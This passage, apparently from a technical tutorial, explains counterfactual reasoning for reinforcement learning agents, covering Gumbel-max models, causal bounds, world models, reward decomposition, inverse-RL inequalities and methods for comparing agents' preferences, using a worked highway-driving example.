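The average shows what usually follows if the agent changes lanes here. A person watching a recorded drive may instead want to know whether the car would have got past the truck this time, given everything else that happened. Kazemi and Paoletti (2022), in *Causal Temporal Reasoning for Markov Decision Processes*, call a question about what will happen after a change interventional, and one about what would have happened on an observed occasion counterfactual. Their example is a robot whose recorded path was rare. Simulating it again under a different policy would seldom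 reproduce the circumstances that led to that path, so ordinary simulation can't easily show what the other policy would have done in those circumstances.

To answer a counterfactual question, researchers first separate chance from everything else. They write each step as

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, uₜ)

where uₜ contains all the randomness and f is a fixed rule, so that the state, the action and uₜ together determine the next state. Researchers call this a structural causal model. The calculation then has three steps. The first is to infer which values of uₜ could have produced the observed run, the second is to replace the action, and the third is to apply f again with the inferred values. An experimenter who runs the simulator can skip the inference, because the program has a record of its random numbers. For a patient's treatment history, no such record exists.

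When there is a finite number of possible states, the usual choice for f is the Gumbel-max model, which Michael Oberst and David Sontag proposed in 2019:

sₜ₊₁ = the state s with the highest value of log P(s | sₜ, aₜ) + Gₛ

Gₛ = −log(−log uₛ), with uₛ drawn evenly between 0 and 1

Each possible next state gets a score equal to the logarithm of its probability plus a random amount Gₛ, and the state with the highest score occurs. Gₛ is drawn from a Gumbel distribution, which ensures that each state occurs with the correct probability. To infer the randomness behind an observed step, a program draws many sets of Gₛ and keeps only those that produce the observed next state. It then applies these sets to the alternative action and counts how often each next state results.

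Suppose the chosen action succeeds half the time, the alternative succeeds 30 percent of the time, and the agent took the chosen action and succeeded. Of the sets of random numbers consistent with that success, 60 percent also make the alternative succeed. This is double the alternative's normal chance, because the observed success suggests favourable luck. If the alternative normally succeeded 70 percent of the time, all of these sets would make it succeed. This follows from a property called counterfactual stability, which means that the outcome stays as observed unless the alternative action raises the probability of some other outcome by a larger factor than that of the observed one.

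### Why the answer isn't fixed

The figure of 60 percent depends on the Gumbel-max model as well as on the probabilities. The clearest case is one in which both actions succeed half the time and the agent took the chosen action and succeeded. Would the alternative have succeeded too? Three causal models fit these facts equally well:

| Source of luck | Both succeed | Only chosen succeeds | Only alternative succeeds | Both fail | Alternative's chance, given the observed success |
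|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coin decides both | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Each action has its own coin | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| One coin, read in opposite ways | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, each action succeeds half the time. More data wouldn't distinguish the three rows, because they differ only in how the two actions' results are paired, and each real occasion shows the result of only one action. Yang and colleagues prove the same point for continuous outcomes, using two models. In the first, both actions lead to the same random state U, so switching actions changes nothing. In the second, the chosen action leads to U and the alternative to −U, so switching reverses the outcome. U comes from a bell curve centred on zero, so −U has the same distribution, and no record of single actions can distinguish the two models.

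A simulator does give a definite answer, but that answer can depend on an arbitrary detail of the code, such as the order in which it lists the possible outcomes. A common way to pick a random outcome is to give each one a stretch of the line from 0 to 1 as long as its probability, in list order, then draw a random number and see which stretch it falls in. Suppose the chosen action leads to passing the truck or getting stuck, and the alternative leads to passing or crashing, each with probability 0.5. If the list runs "pass, stuck, crash", numbers below 0.5 mean "pass" for both actions, so a car that passed would also have passed with the alternative. If the list runs "stuck, pass, crash", numbers above 0.5 mean "pass" for the chosen action but "crash" for the alternative, so a car that passed would have crashed with the alternative. Kazemi and Paoletti warn that this method is highly sensitive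 to the order of the states and lacks counterfactual stability.

Averages don't have this problem. Any simulator with the right transition probabilities can support claims about what an agent's choices tend to bring about, and shared randomness only reduces the number of runs needed. But a video captioned "this is what would have happened" also depends on an assumption about how random outcomes under one action relate to those under another. The share of pairs in which the alternative does worse depends on the same assumption. In the coin example, that share is zero, a quarter or a half, depending on the row.

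### Bounds instead of a single answer

Without a reason to choose one causal model, a researcher can compute the range of answers across all of them. This looks hopeless at first. One way to represent every possible model is to list all the ways of assigning a next state to each pair of state and action, and then to vary the probabilities of those assignments. A grid of 16 squares with four moves has 16⁶⁴ assignments, or about 10⁷⁷. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the range nevertheless reduces to short formulas. Let p be the probability of the observed outcome under the chosen action, and q the usual probability of some outcome under the alternative. With no further assumptions, the counterfactual probability of that outcome lies between:

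lower bound = max(0, (p + q − 1) / p)

upper bound = min(1, q / p)

The two outcomes can't occur together more often than the less likely one occurs, and they must occur together at least p + q − 1 of the time if p + q is more than 1. Dividing these bounds by p limits them to the cases where the observed outcome occurred. For the coins, p = q = 0.5, so the range is 0 to 1, which rules nothing out. If p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, the range is only 0.11 to 0.22. Counterfactual questions are therefore much easier to answer where chance plays a small part.

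Assumptions narrow the range of possible answers. Counterfactual stability alone forces the answer in the coin case to 1, although the data are the same as before. Lally and colleagues add counterfactual monotonicity, which says that an outcome that occurred can't be less likely than usual under the alternative, and one that could have occurred but didn't can't be more likely than usual. They introduced it because Gumbel-max can give odd results. In their example, an observed step led to state 1, but could have led to state 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The alternative can lead only to state 0 or state 2, with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. The observation gives no reason to favour either, since both were equally likely and neither occurred, yet Gumbel-max changes the probabilities to 0.35 and 0.65. With both assumptions, they stay at 0.4 and 0.6. Monotonicity sounds reasonable,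 but it is an assumption about luck that the transition probabilities can't confirm.

The assumptions narrow the range by different amounts in different environments. In a grid world where moves usually went as intended, the average range was 0.10 wide without assumptions and 0.08 with both. In a much more random version, it was 0.65 without them and still 0.55 with them. This uncertainty also builds up from step to step. Lally and colleagues searched for better sequences of actions in a simulation of sepsis treatment and compared the worst results that any admissible causal model allowed. Sequences chosen with the bounds averaged 1,660 in this worst case, while those chosen with Gumbel-max averaged −85.

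These formulas require exact transition probabilities, which an experimenter can get from a simple simulator but has to estimate for a hospital. A later paper, *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026), allows each probability to lie anywhere in an interval estimated from data. If the data only show that p is between 0.8 and 0.95 and q is between 0.1 and 0.3, the range in the last example grows from 0.11–0.22 to 0–0.375.

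Lally and colleagues tested the method on a grid world in which the policy's true value was 333. With exact probabilities, the lower and upper bounds averaged 249 and 387 over 100 observed runs. With probabilities estimated from 10,000 simulated runs, they averaged 183 and 398, and with a million runs, 241 and 389. More data removed nearly all the width added by estimation, but not the width that comes from not knowing the causal model. They also looked for the smallest number of changed actions that would guarantee a given average result. In one grid-world run that ended in a fire, changing one action avoided the fire in most counterfactual runs. Reaching the goal took two changes, and even with both, only a little over 60 percent of the runs reached it. Gumbel-max often underestimated how many changes were necessary, so someone relying on it for an explanation might blame a failure on one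 decision when changing that decision wouldn't reliably have prevented it.

### When the observed run stops mattering

A further problem with counterfactuals over many steps is that the observed run can lose all influence on the alternative future. Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024) showed this for Gumbel-max in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes*. Each random amount Gₛ belongs to one possible next state. Seeing which state occurred gives information about the amounts for states that could have occurred, but none about the amounts for states that were impossible. If the alternative future has drifted so far that its possible next states don't overlap with those of the observed run at the same step, the program has to draw fresh random numbers using the ordinary transition probabilities. The result then describes what usually happens, even though it looks like an account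 of this particular occasion.

In a finely detailed environment, the original future could lose its influence on the alternative one almost at once. If the state includes the car's exact position, a car that changed speed a second ago may already have no possible next state in common with the car in the original future. This loss of influence comes from Gumbel-max, not from counterfactuals in general. A causal model could attach the randomness to events instead of states, so that a gust of wind or a driver's sudden braking affects both futures wherever the agent's car is. The simulator with a separate random stream for each vehicle works this way.

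Kazemi and colleagues restrict the search for better actions to futures in which the observed run regains some influence within a set number of steps. In a four-by-four grid, they started from a run that fell into a dangerous square at the third step. The search found no improvement with a limit of six steps or fewer, but with seven it found a way to the goal. In a simulated epidemic, the recorded policy did nothing while an infection spread from one person. Without the restriction, the best counterfactual was to vaccinate that person immediately, which ended the epidemic and made the rest of the recorded run irrelevant. So the alternatives that would change the outcome most may also be the ones for which the observed run provides the least evidence.

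### When there is no simulator

Nobody can restore a real robot or patient to the branch state. Researchers can instead train a world model, a neural network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. A rollout feeds each prediction back in as the next input, so errors accumulate. Suppose that at each step the network adds one unit of error and the environment magnifies existing errors by 20 percent. After seven steps the error is about 13 units, and after twenty it is about 187. If the environment dampened errors instead, they would level off, so the number of steps for which a rollout is usable depends on the task as well as the network.

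Comparing two futures helps a little, because errors that affect both equally cancel out. If the world model makes every car two metres per second too fast, the difference in speed is still correct. Errors that depend on the action don't cancel, and they are likely to be worse for the alternative. Yang and colleagues point out that a policy that always takes the same action in a given situation provides no evidence about the other actions. If the training data come from the agent under inspection, they may contain no examples of the forced action in that situation. Missing information can also cause errors. If human drivers changed lanes only after checking a mirror, and the data leave out what they saw, the model may learn that changing lanes is always safe.

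*Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) studies counterfactual world models, which take the observed step as an extra input and predict how it would have differed under another action. The paper compares ordinary world models to image generation and counterfactual ones to image editing. Its central claim is that counterfactual models are easier to learn when the environment's randomness is harder to predict than the effects of actions. For example, an ordinary model has to learn how often each kind of obstacle appears, whereas a counterfactual model can copy the obstacle from the observed step.

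They train such models in two ways. If a simulator is available, they use pairs of outcomes generated with the same randomness. Otherwise they start from an ordinary diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image through many small corrections. They run it backwards to find the noise that would have produced the observed next image, then forwards from that noise with a different action. In theory, this can give exact counterfactuals even if the original model is wrong about how often things happen. For example, a model that generates too many birds could still correctly predict the result of jumping over a particular cactus.

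In two simple tasks, an agent had to choose the number it was shown while random noise or other agents' choices disturbed its reward. As these disturbances grew, the counterfactual models became easier to learn than ordinary ones. Kim and colleagues then tested the diffusion method on Chrome Dino, a browser game in which a dinosaur jumps over cacti and ducks under birds. The counterfactual model's obstacles differed from the observed ones by 2.34 on a pixel measure, compared with 9.57 for the ordinary model. This measure favours the counterfactual model, because the ordinary model doesn't receive the observed obstacles as input and so can't be expected to reproduce them. But the counterfactual model's images also scored better on a standard measure of realism, at 15.9 compared with 37.7 (lower is better).

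Over fifteen training runs, agents trained with the counterfactual model hit 3.8 percent of obstacles on average, compared with 7.9 percent for agents trained with the ordinary model. The spread was 1.2 points with the counterfactual model and 14.1 with the ordinary one. If these are standard deviations, the averages differ by only about 1.1 standard errors, so the evidence for more consistent training is stronger than the evidence for fewer collisions.

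These results don't establish that an inspector could rely on the model's long rollouts. Kim and colleagues prove an upper limit on the average error in an alternative future's reward. That limit grows in proportion to the number of steps left, and four times as many training pairs would halve it. It also grows as the alternative future enters states that were rare in training, and a forced action may lead to such states. Any causal model the network learns is useful for training an agent if it matches the transition probabilities, because the choice of model affects how noisy the training estimates are but not whether they are right on average. However, the explanation of a single occasion can depend on which causal model the network learned.

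*WhatIf* describes a model for robots that handle objects. When a gripper pushes a red block into a blue one, the model infers properties such as mass and friction, then uses them to predict the result of a grasp or a harder push. Objects that neither action affects keep their observed outcome. Yang and colleagues propose testing these predictions against cloned simulators but report no measured results. In training, the network predicts the outcome of another action, infers the circumstances from that prediction, and then has to recover the original outcome. This round trip penalises networks that confuse the effects of the action with the circumstances. But it can't distinguish between two models the paper itself gives, one where both actions produce U and one where they produce U and −U, because reversing the sign twice restores the original. A network could therefore pass this check and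 fit every recorded step but still be wrong about what would have happened under the other action.

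## Reading preferences from pairs of futures

In an invented example, Agent 1 has two possible highway futures. Its training reward gives 8 for a step in the right lane, 3 for a lane change and 1 for a fast step. In the chosen future, the car stays in the right lane at moderate speed for all seven steps. In the alternative future, the experimenter makes the car move left, and a truck blocks its way back until the fourth step. The car drives fast while it is out of the right lane.

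| | Chosen | Alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in the right lane | 7 | 4 | +3 |
| Lane changes | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Fast steps | 0 | 3 | −3 |

To keep the arithmetic short, the example ignores discounting, makes the right-lane reward all-or-nothing, and treats the two final states as the same, although the faster car would end up a little further down the road.

### Videos, counts and sets

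A side-by-side video shows everything in this table, as well as things nobody thought to count, such as how closely the car follows the truck. But viewers have to count the outcomes themselves, and a swerve is easier to notice than three extra seconds in a lane. Counts are easy to compare across hundreds of pairs, but they cover only the outcomes the inspector chose to list.

Van der Waa and colleagues describe each future in words a user would recognise. They train classifiers, small programs that sort inputs into categories, to translate each simulated state into concepts such as "next to a forest" and each action into outcomes such as "in a trap". Together, these descriptions form a set called the Path. With π_t for the agent's learned policy and π_f for the policy built from the user's question, the consequences found only in the agent's own future are:

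Path(s,π_t) \ Path(s,π_f)

A fuller explanation lists everything that occurs in exactly one of the two futures. The developer can also mark outcomes as good or bad, but these labels only affect the wording of the explanation and aren't evidence of the agent's preferences.

Sets work well when one future contains something the other lacks, such as a fall into a trap. They work badly for the highway pair because both futures include the right lane. Lane changes and fast driving are unique to the alternative, but nothing is unique to the chosen future, so the user would learn what the agent gave up but not what it gained. Counts are better for anything that builds up over time.

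When the environment is random, van der Waa and colleagues suggest following the most probable transition at every step. This can hide serious risks. If every step carries a 10 percent chance of falling into a trap, the resulting path never includes a trap, although 52 percent of seven-step runs would. As an alternative, van der Waa and colleagues mention a Markov chain, which keeps the probabilities.

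### Splitting the action value by kind of reward

Counts don't show how much each difference contributes to the agent's action values. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, divide the training reward into a sum of parts and have the agent learn a separate action value for each part c. For a chosen action a and an alternative a′:

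Q(s,a) = Σ Q_c(s,a)

Δ_c = Q_c(s,a) − Q_c(s,a′)

A bar chart of the differences Δ_c shows which reward components favor the chosen action and which count against it. In the highway pair, correct estimates would give +24 for the right lane, −6 for lane changes and −3 for speed, a net advantage of 15.

Some agents have more than ten kinds of reward, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a shorter explanation, the minimal sufficient explanation. The program adds up the disadvantages of the chosen action, here 6 + 3 = 9. It then collects advantages, largest first, until their total exceeds 9. Here the right lane is enough by itself. To show why every collected advantage is necessary, the program leaves out the smallest one and looks for the fewest disadvantages that outweigh the other collected advantages. The right lane was the only advantage collected, so none remain and a single disadvantage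 is enough. The program picks the largest, lane changes. The resulting explanation is that the right lane outweighed the lost lane changes. It omits the lost speed, which a passenger might well have asked about.

The length of a bar depends on how often something happens and how much reward it earns each time. Three right-lane steps worth 8 each give a bar of 24, as would twenty-four steps worth 1 each. Dividing each bar by the matching difference in the table gives the original weights of 8, 3 and 1. In practice this is only a rough check, because the bars are a network's estimates for the whole future, while the counts come from seven steps of one run.

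Amitai and colleagues combine the two by showing bars beside their videos. Their agents have one part for each of the three positive rewards, so collisions have no bar of their own. A likely crash would tend to shrink all three bars, because the agent gets no reward after crashing.

The bars can also mislead if training computes the parts separately. An earlier method, Hybrid Reward Architecture, moves each part's estimate towards

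r_c + γ max Q_c(s′,a′)

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the next actions a′. This assumes that from the next step on, the agent will pursue only that one kind of reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead find the next action a⁺ with the highest total value and use it for every part:

r_c + γ Q_c(s′,a⁺)

They prove that this rule converges to the correct parts when a table stores a value for each state and action. In a small grid with cliffs, gold and treasure, the agent trained with the older rule stopped directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall until the episode ended. It estimated the value of gold as if it would fetch the gold later, and the value of treasure as if the treasure would still be there. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode, so the agent always gave waiting a higher value. Amitai and colleagues cite the same architecture for their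 network, so their bars are reliable only if training used a common next action for all three parts.

Bars can be surprising even when they are correct. In LunarLander, Juozapaitis and colleagues found that the agent's choices depended almost entirely on shaping rewards, which designers add to guide learning. Near the landing pad, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most, the agent preferred firing its main engine largely because of the rewards for low velocity and for being close to the pad. The researchers also noticed large positive values for reward components that could only be penalties, and traced them to errors that training had amplified. Checking for impossible signs like these is worthwhile before interpreting any bars.

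*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the approach to actor-critic agents, in which one network picks actions and another estimates values. Both versions require a training reward that designers can split into parts.

### Influence predictors

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, leave the agent unchanged and train additional networks alongside it, one for each class of reward. These influence predictors learn from the agent's experience by the rule:

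U_c(s,a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′,a′)

To compare two futures, the program takes the highest influence in each state and averages these values over each path. It then assigns each class of reward to the path with the higher average and turns the result into a sentence. For instance, if the way up passes near some stairs, the program outputs the explanation "going down feels safer".

Influence measures how quickly the agent could reach the stairs if it tried to, although the sentence suggests that the agent expects a fall on the way up. The rule takes the absolute value of the penalty, which turns it into a quantity to maximise, and then calculates the maximum as if the agent headed straight for the stairs. Suppose falling down the stairs carries a penalty of 1, and the agent could get there in two steps but never does. Its expected loss from the stairs is zero, but their influence is 0.5, because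 the predictors in this experiment used γ = 0.5. Influence is therefore a reasonable way to describe a route as close to danger, but it doesn't measure the risk of an accident.

The agent used γ = 0.99. A reward delayed by nine steps keeps 91 percent of its value in the agent's estimates but 0.2 percent in the predictors' estimates. A distant goal could therefore determine the agent's choice and barely appear in the explanation.

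Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested how well the predictors matched the agent in this grid world. The agent took the action with the highest positive influence minus negative influence 72 percent of the time, and 83 percent of the time where at least one influence exceeded 0.1. They then trained fifteen predictors for Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, with the same learning algorithm and discount factor as the agent. Over nine runs, the combined influences differed from the agent's values by only about 3 percent. But a diamond added 50 to the reward in this version of the game, while every other achievement added or subtracted at most 1, so the total could match closely even if the predictors for wood or zombies were badly wrong.

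### Questions in plain language

*TalkToAgent* uses five language-model programs to turn an ordinary question into a comparison, because most users don't ask about action values. One program chooses the type of analysis, one writes any code the analysis needs, two check and repair that code, and one explains the resulting graphs. The paper tests this on a system of four connected water tanks, where the agent sets the voltages of two pumps to keep the lower two tanks at target levels.

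An action-based question, such as what would happen with pump 1 at 2.5 volts, fixes the action for a chosen period. A policy-based question leads the program to write a new controller. For a behaviour-based question, such as one about a more cautious agent, it adjusts the original actions a_t with a smoothing factor α:

a′_t = a′_{t−1} + α(a_t − a′_{t−1})

Suppose the agent raises a voltage from 2 to 4 and keeps it there. With α = 0.3, the cautious version climbs through 2.6, 3.02 and 3.31. With α = 1.5, the aggressive version jumps to 5, falls to 3.5 and rises to 4.25. So "aggressive" here means overshooting, which may not be what the user meant. For opposite behaviour, the program uses a different formula, which reverses each change from the starting voltage.

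With GPT-4.1 and a few worked examples in its instructions, the system chose the right type of analysis for 97.5 percent of 90 test questions. Most errors involved behaviour-based questions such as "keep the same action", which could also count as action-based.

A trade-off can easily look like a preference. In one comparison, the water in one lower tank first moved the wrong way after a change of target. Under the opposite behaviour, this wrong-way movement was smaller in that tank but larger in the other, and control was worse overall. The agent had accepted a temporary error in one tank to limit errors in the other. This trade-off came from the pipes that connect the tanks, not from a preference for the second tank, since the training reward penalises errors in both equally.

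*TalkToAgent* can also rewrite the reward function's code to return each part of the reward separately, then add up each part along a simulated future. This avoids retraining the agent and uses simulated rewards instead of a network's estimates, but it leaves out anything that happens after the simulation ends. The program that writes the explanations also receives a description of the tanks and could produce a plausible account from that alone, so its explanations need to be checked against these numbers.

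### From one pair to an inequality

When the training reward is unknown, counts can still narrow down what it might be. Let R, C and H stand for the reward for a right-lane step, a lane change and a fast step. The chosen future earns 7R and the alternative earns 4R + 2C + 3H. With Agent 1's weights, that is 56 against 41. If the agent picked the future with the higher total, then:

7R ≥ 4R + 2C + 3H

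3R − 2C − 3H ≥ 0

This is a small case of a theorem that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published in 2000 and that *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) restates. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behaviour. In the theorem, w is the list of weights and μ(s,a) is the discounted number of times each outcome is expected after action a. If a is an optimal action in state s, then for every other action b:

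w · (μ(s,a) − μ(s,b)) ≥ 0

The three highway agents give these results for the invented pair:

| Agent | R, C, H | 3R − 2C − 3H | Consistent with the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 3, 1 | 15 | Yes |
| 2 | 1, 5, 8 | −31 | No |
| 3 | 5, 8, 1 | −4 | No |

So a policy that makes this choice can't be optimal for the weights of Agent 2 or Agent 3. Discounting doesn't change the outcome here. With γ = 0.9, the three results are 13.8, −27.6 and −3.0.

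However, the pair doesn't show whether the agent prefers lane changes or fast steps, because the inequality still holds, with a result of 13, if lane changes are worth 1 and fast steps 3 instead of the reverse. It also doesn't show that a right-lane step is worth more than a lane change, since weights of 8 for right-lane steps, 10 for lane changes and 1 for fast steps also satisfy the inequality, with a result of 1. If all three weights are positive, the inequality proves only that R is greater than H, though a viewer might easily conclude that the agent likes the right lane best.

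COViz would be unlikely to show anyone this pair, because its last-state importance is close to zero.

### Choosing the next pair

To find out whether the agent prefers lane changes to speed, the inspector needs a branch state where the right lane plays no part. Suppose a line of trucks fills the right lane throughout both futures. The chosen future has two lane changes and three fast steps, and the alternative has no lane changes and seven fast steps. Then:

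2C + 3H ≥ 7H, so C ≥ 2H

Agent 1's weights pass, but the version with a weight of 1 for lane changes and 3 for speed fails. A lane change is therefore worth at least two fast steps.

We still don't know whether the agent values the right lane more than lane changes. To find out, we could compare two futures with equal speeds, where the car leaves the right lane for a single step in the alternative future. If the agent chooses to stay, then 7R ≥ 6R + 2C, so R ≥ 2C, which completes the order of its preferences.

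*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) measures how informative an example is by how much it narrows the possible weights, which it represents as points on a sphere. Three positive weights that add up to 1 can be represented more simply as points in a triangle. The original pair leaves 30 percent of the triangle's area, the pair with the trucks reduces this to 11 percent, and the single step out of the right lane reduces it to 5 percent. The last two pairs together make the original one redundant. An inspector with many recorded pairs could therefore calculate how much area each would remove and show the most informative ones first.

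An alternative future can also reveal things that the agent's own run can't. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) distinguishes comparisons of two trajectories from emergency stops, which compare a run only with its own beginning. A stop gives information only about outcomes that occur in that run. The chosen future in the highway example has no lane changes or fast steps, so cutting it short would reveal nothing about their value.

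The environment also limits what comparisons can reveal. If every car in the right lane of a road has to drive slowly, no pair of futures from that road can separate a preference for the lane from a preference for low speed. The same paper proves that a second environment can rule out weights that the first left open, provided it offers differences in outcomes that the first doesn't. Even then, the inequalities only limit the ratios between weights, since doubling every weight leaves the preferences unchanged. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) argues that behaviour in a single task always fits infinitely many reward functions.

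### Many pairs and their exceptions

The theorem is about expected outcomes, so the inspector should repeat each pair with different random numbers and average the counts before writing down an inequality. Some pairs will then show no trade-off. If the chosen future has more right-lane steps, more lane changes and more fast steps, any positive weights explain the choice, so the inspector learns nothing about the weights from such pairs, however many there are. The method in *Know your Trajectory* produces many pairs from a single path, but neighbouring states on a path are often almost the same situation, so these pairs are weaker evidence than the same number from separate drives.

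With real agents, there may be no set of weights that satisfies every inequality. If d_i is the list of average differences for pair i, the inspector can look for positive weights that add up to 1 and make the total shortfall as small as possible:

minimise Σ max(0, −w · d_i)

Without the condition on the sum, setting every weight to zero would solve the problem perfectly and explain nothing.

The pairs that still don't fit deserve as much attention as the weights. Suppose the agent's choices fit the order above in 36 of 40 randomly drawn states, but in the other four it gives up two right-lane steps for two fast ones. Those four choices imply H ≥ R, which contradicts the rest. If the contradiction disappears with more runs, it was noise. If it remains and all four states have a vehicle closing in from behind, the car probably keeps right unless another vehicle is approaching fast. That rule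 would describe the agent more accurately than any single set of weights. The inspector should report how many states fit the order, how many don't, and what the exceptions have in common.

### When the inequalities mislead

Reading a choice as an inequality assumes that the choice was good by the agent's own standard. If the policy is far from optimal, its mistakes will look like preferences. Scattered mistakes produce contradictions that remain after many runs, especially in situations that were rare in training. Consistent mistakes are harder to detect. For example, an agent that never learned to overtake produces the same inequalities as one that gets little reward for speed. If the training reward is known, the inspector can check whether the alternatives earn more on average than the agent's choices. Otherwise, further training may help, since the mistake may disappear if the agent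 learns to overtake.

The list of outcomes may also be incomplete. One sign is that the agent makes opposite choices in two pairs with the same differences in counts. Another is that the exceptions share a feature that isn't on the list, like the approaching vehicle. But if the missing outcome always accompanies a listed one, there may be no sign. Suppose the agent keeps right because fewer cars come near it there, and the inspector tracks lanes but not near misses. The inspector will then use the inequalities to attribute the entire effect to the right lane. A branch state with a crowded right lane and an empty left one would separate the two explanations.

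Finally, the inequality leaves out everything after the seventh step, so it requires the two last states to be worth about the same. Last-state importance is a good test of this. If the score isn't close to zero, the inspector can extend both futures and see whether the counts keep diverging.

A difference between the last states matters more when a set of weights failed narrowly. Agent 3's weights failed by 4. If the faster car ended up boxed in and missed one later lane change, worth 8 to Agent 3, staying right would have been the better choice for Agent 3 too, and the pair would no longer rule it out. Agent 2's weights failed by 31, so the faster car would have to lose four fast steps, worth 32 in all, for staying right to be the better choice for Agent 2.

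## Comparing two agents or inspecting a learned reward function

An agent that never learned to overtake can look exactly like one that gets little reward for speed. Running a second agent on the same road can help distinguish between these explanations. This comparison also suits anyone choosing between two trained agents, because the alternative future shows what could happen if they chose the other one.

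### Letting two agents part ways

Amitai and Amir's DISAGREEMENTS algorithm compares two agents by running one, called the Leader, and checking in every state what the other, the Disagreer, would do. Where their actions differ, the Disagreer takes over for a fixed number of steps. The algorithm saves that future, returns to the state where they disagreed, and lets the Leader continue until the next disagreement. For highway driving, Amitai and Amir ran ten drives, followed the Disagreer for ten steps each time, and kept five pairs of futures. Amitai and colleagues later built COViz on this method, using a forced action instead of a second agent.

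The Disagreer chooses every action in its future, so the pair shows two complete ways of driving. But the Leader's actions determine which states come up. A cautious Leader may never get close enough to another car to show how a bolder agent handles a narrow gap. Amitai and Amir therefore repeat the process with the roles reversed.

The ranking has a flaw if the aim is to find differences in preference. The method rescales each agent's action values to run from 0 to 1, adds the two agents' values for each end state, and computes last-state importance as the difference between the sums. Suppose each agent rates the end of its own future at 0.9 and the end of the other's at 0.3. The sum for each end is 1.2, so the pair scores zero even though each agent prefers its own end. If both agents rate one end at 0.9 and the other at 0.3, the sums are 1.8 and 0.6, and the pair scores 1.2. The top-ranked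 pairs are therefore those where both agents' estimates favour the same end.

That is fine for finding out which agent is better. Amitai and Amir's three agents for the game Frogger differed in skill, with average game scores of 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. But Amitai and Amir also used the score to compare highway agents with different rewards. One was rewarded for driving fast and in the right lane, and another for keeping its distance from other cars. For agents like these, it would make more sense to compute each agent's gap between the two ends and add the gaps. The clash of preferences would then score 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2.

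Counting how often two agents disagree can't replace comparing the states they end up in. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) gives an example in which two agents alternate between opposite actions, so they disagree at every step but still finish in nearly the same state.

### Skill or preference

Two agents can choose actions that lead to different outcomes without having different preferences. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) approximates policies by logical rules. In its game with an adversary, the "good" agents' policies differed from one another nearly as much as from the adversary's, even though the good agents had all trained for the same task. In a warehouse task, by contrast, two agents working together became more alike as training went on.

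Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, try to separate the two causes. They call a difference ability-based if one agent is simply better at the task, and preference-based if both are competent but follow different strategies. From each disagreement they run both agents for k steps, and they keep the pair only if it meets three conditions:

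- **Confidence.** The agents strongly favour their own actions. The program applies the softmax function to each agent's action values, which turns them into positive shares that add up to 1, and takes the largest share. The average of the two agents' largest shares must exceed a threshold between 0.8 and 1.0.
- **Similar value at the branch.** The agents' values for the branch state, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, differ by less than a threshold of at most 0.1.
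- **Similar value at the ends.** The first agent's value for the end of its own future and the second agent's value for the end of its own differ by less than a threshold of at most 0.1.

Gajcin and colleagues attribute a disagreement between two agents to their preferences when both agents rate the situation as equally promising and reach equally good outcomes by different routes. If one agent rates its outcome much lower than the other rates its own, they attribute the disagreement to that agent's weaker ability.

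The program then runs a paired t-test on each feature, such as speed, in the last states of the remaining pairs. The test checks whether the average difference between the two agents is larger than chance would easily produce. If the p-value is below 0.05, the program reports that one agent "prefers" higher or lower values of that feature.

### Merging in front or behind

Gajcin and colleagues tested the method on a simulated three-lane road. The agent starts in the centre lane and has to merge into the right lane, where another car drives straight at a constant speed. It can slow down and merge behind that car, or speed up and merge in front.

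The cautious baseline agent got no reward for progress along the road. The other agents got a progress weight of 1 to 4, and every other weight stayed the same. For each weight, Gajcin and colleagues trained two agents for 100,000 steps and a third for only 10,000, which wasn't enough for it to learn any meaningful strategy. They then compared agents over 1,000 episodes, with ten-step futures and thresholds of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The table gives the number of disagreements that passed the filter, out of all those found:

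| Progress weight | Against the cautious agent | Against an agent with the same reward | Against the barely trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 1,490 | 0 of 2,910 | 0 of 2,691 |
| 2 | 182 of 2,779 | 0 of 2,000 | 0 of 2,001 |
| 3 | 216 of 2,464 | 0 of 1,843 | 0 of 2,006 |
| 4 | 927 of 2,756 | 0 of 2,000 | 0 of 3,000 |

The agent with a weight of 1 merged behind the other car, as the cautious agent did, and the agents with higher weights merged in front. So the filter found preference-based disagreements exactly where the strategies differed, and it let through none of the 18,451 disagreements in the two control columns. It is also strict, since at a weight of 3 it rejected 91 percent of the disagreements between two agents that clearly drove differently.

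The disagreement totals are weaker evidence than their size suggests. Three of them are exact multiples of 1,000 and another is 2,001, which suggests that many of the 1,000 episodes were nearly identical. A t-test that treats such episodes as independent will give p-values that are too small.

According to the resulting explanation, the cautious agent prefers states with smaller x and y positions, a smaller heading, lower speed, and a larger steering angle. Lower speed and less progress along the road describe a car that merges behind. But the steering angle may only reflect where each car was in its manoeuvre when the ten steps ran out, so "prefers" is too strong a word for it.

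### How the filter can fail

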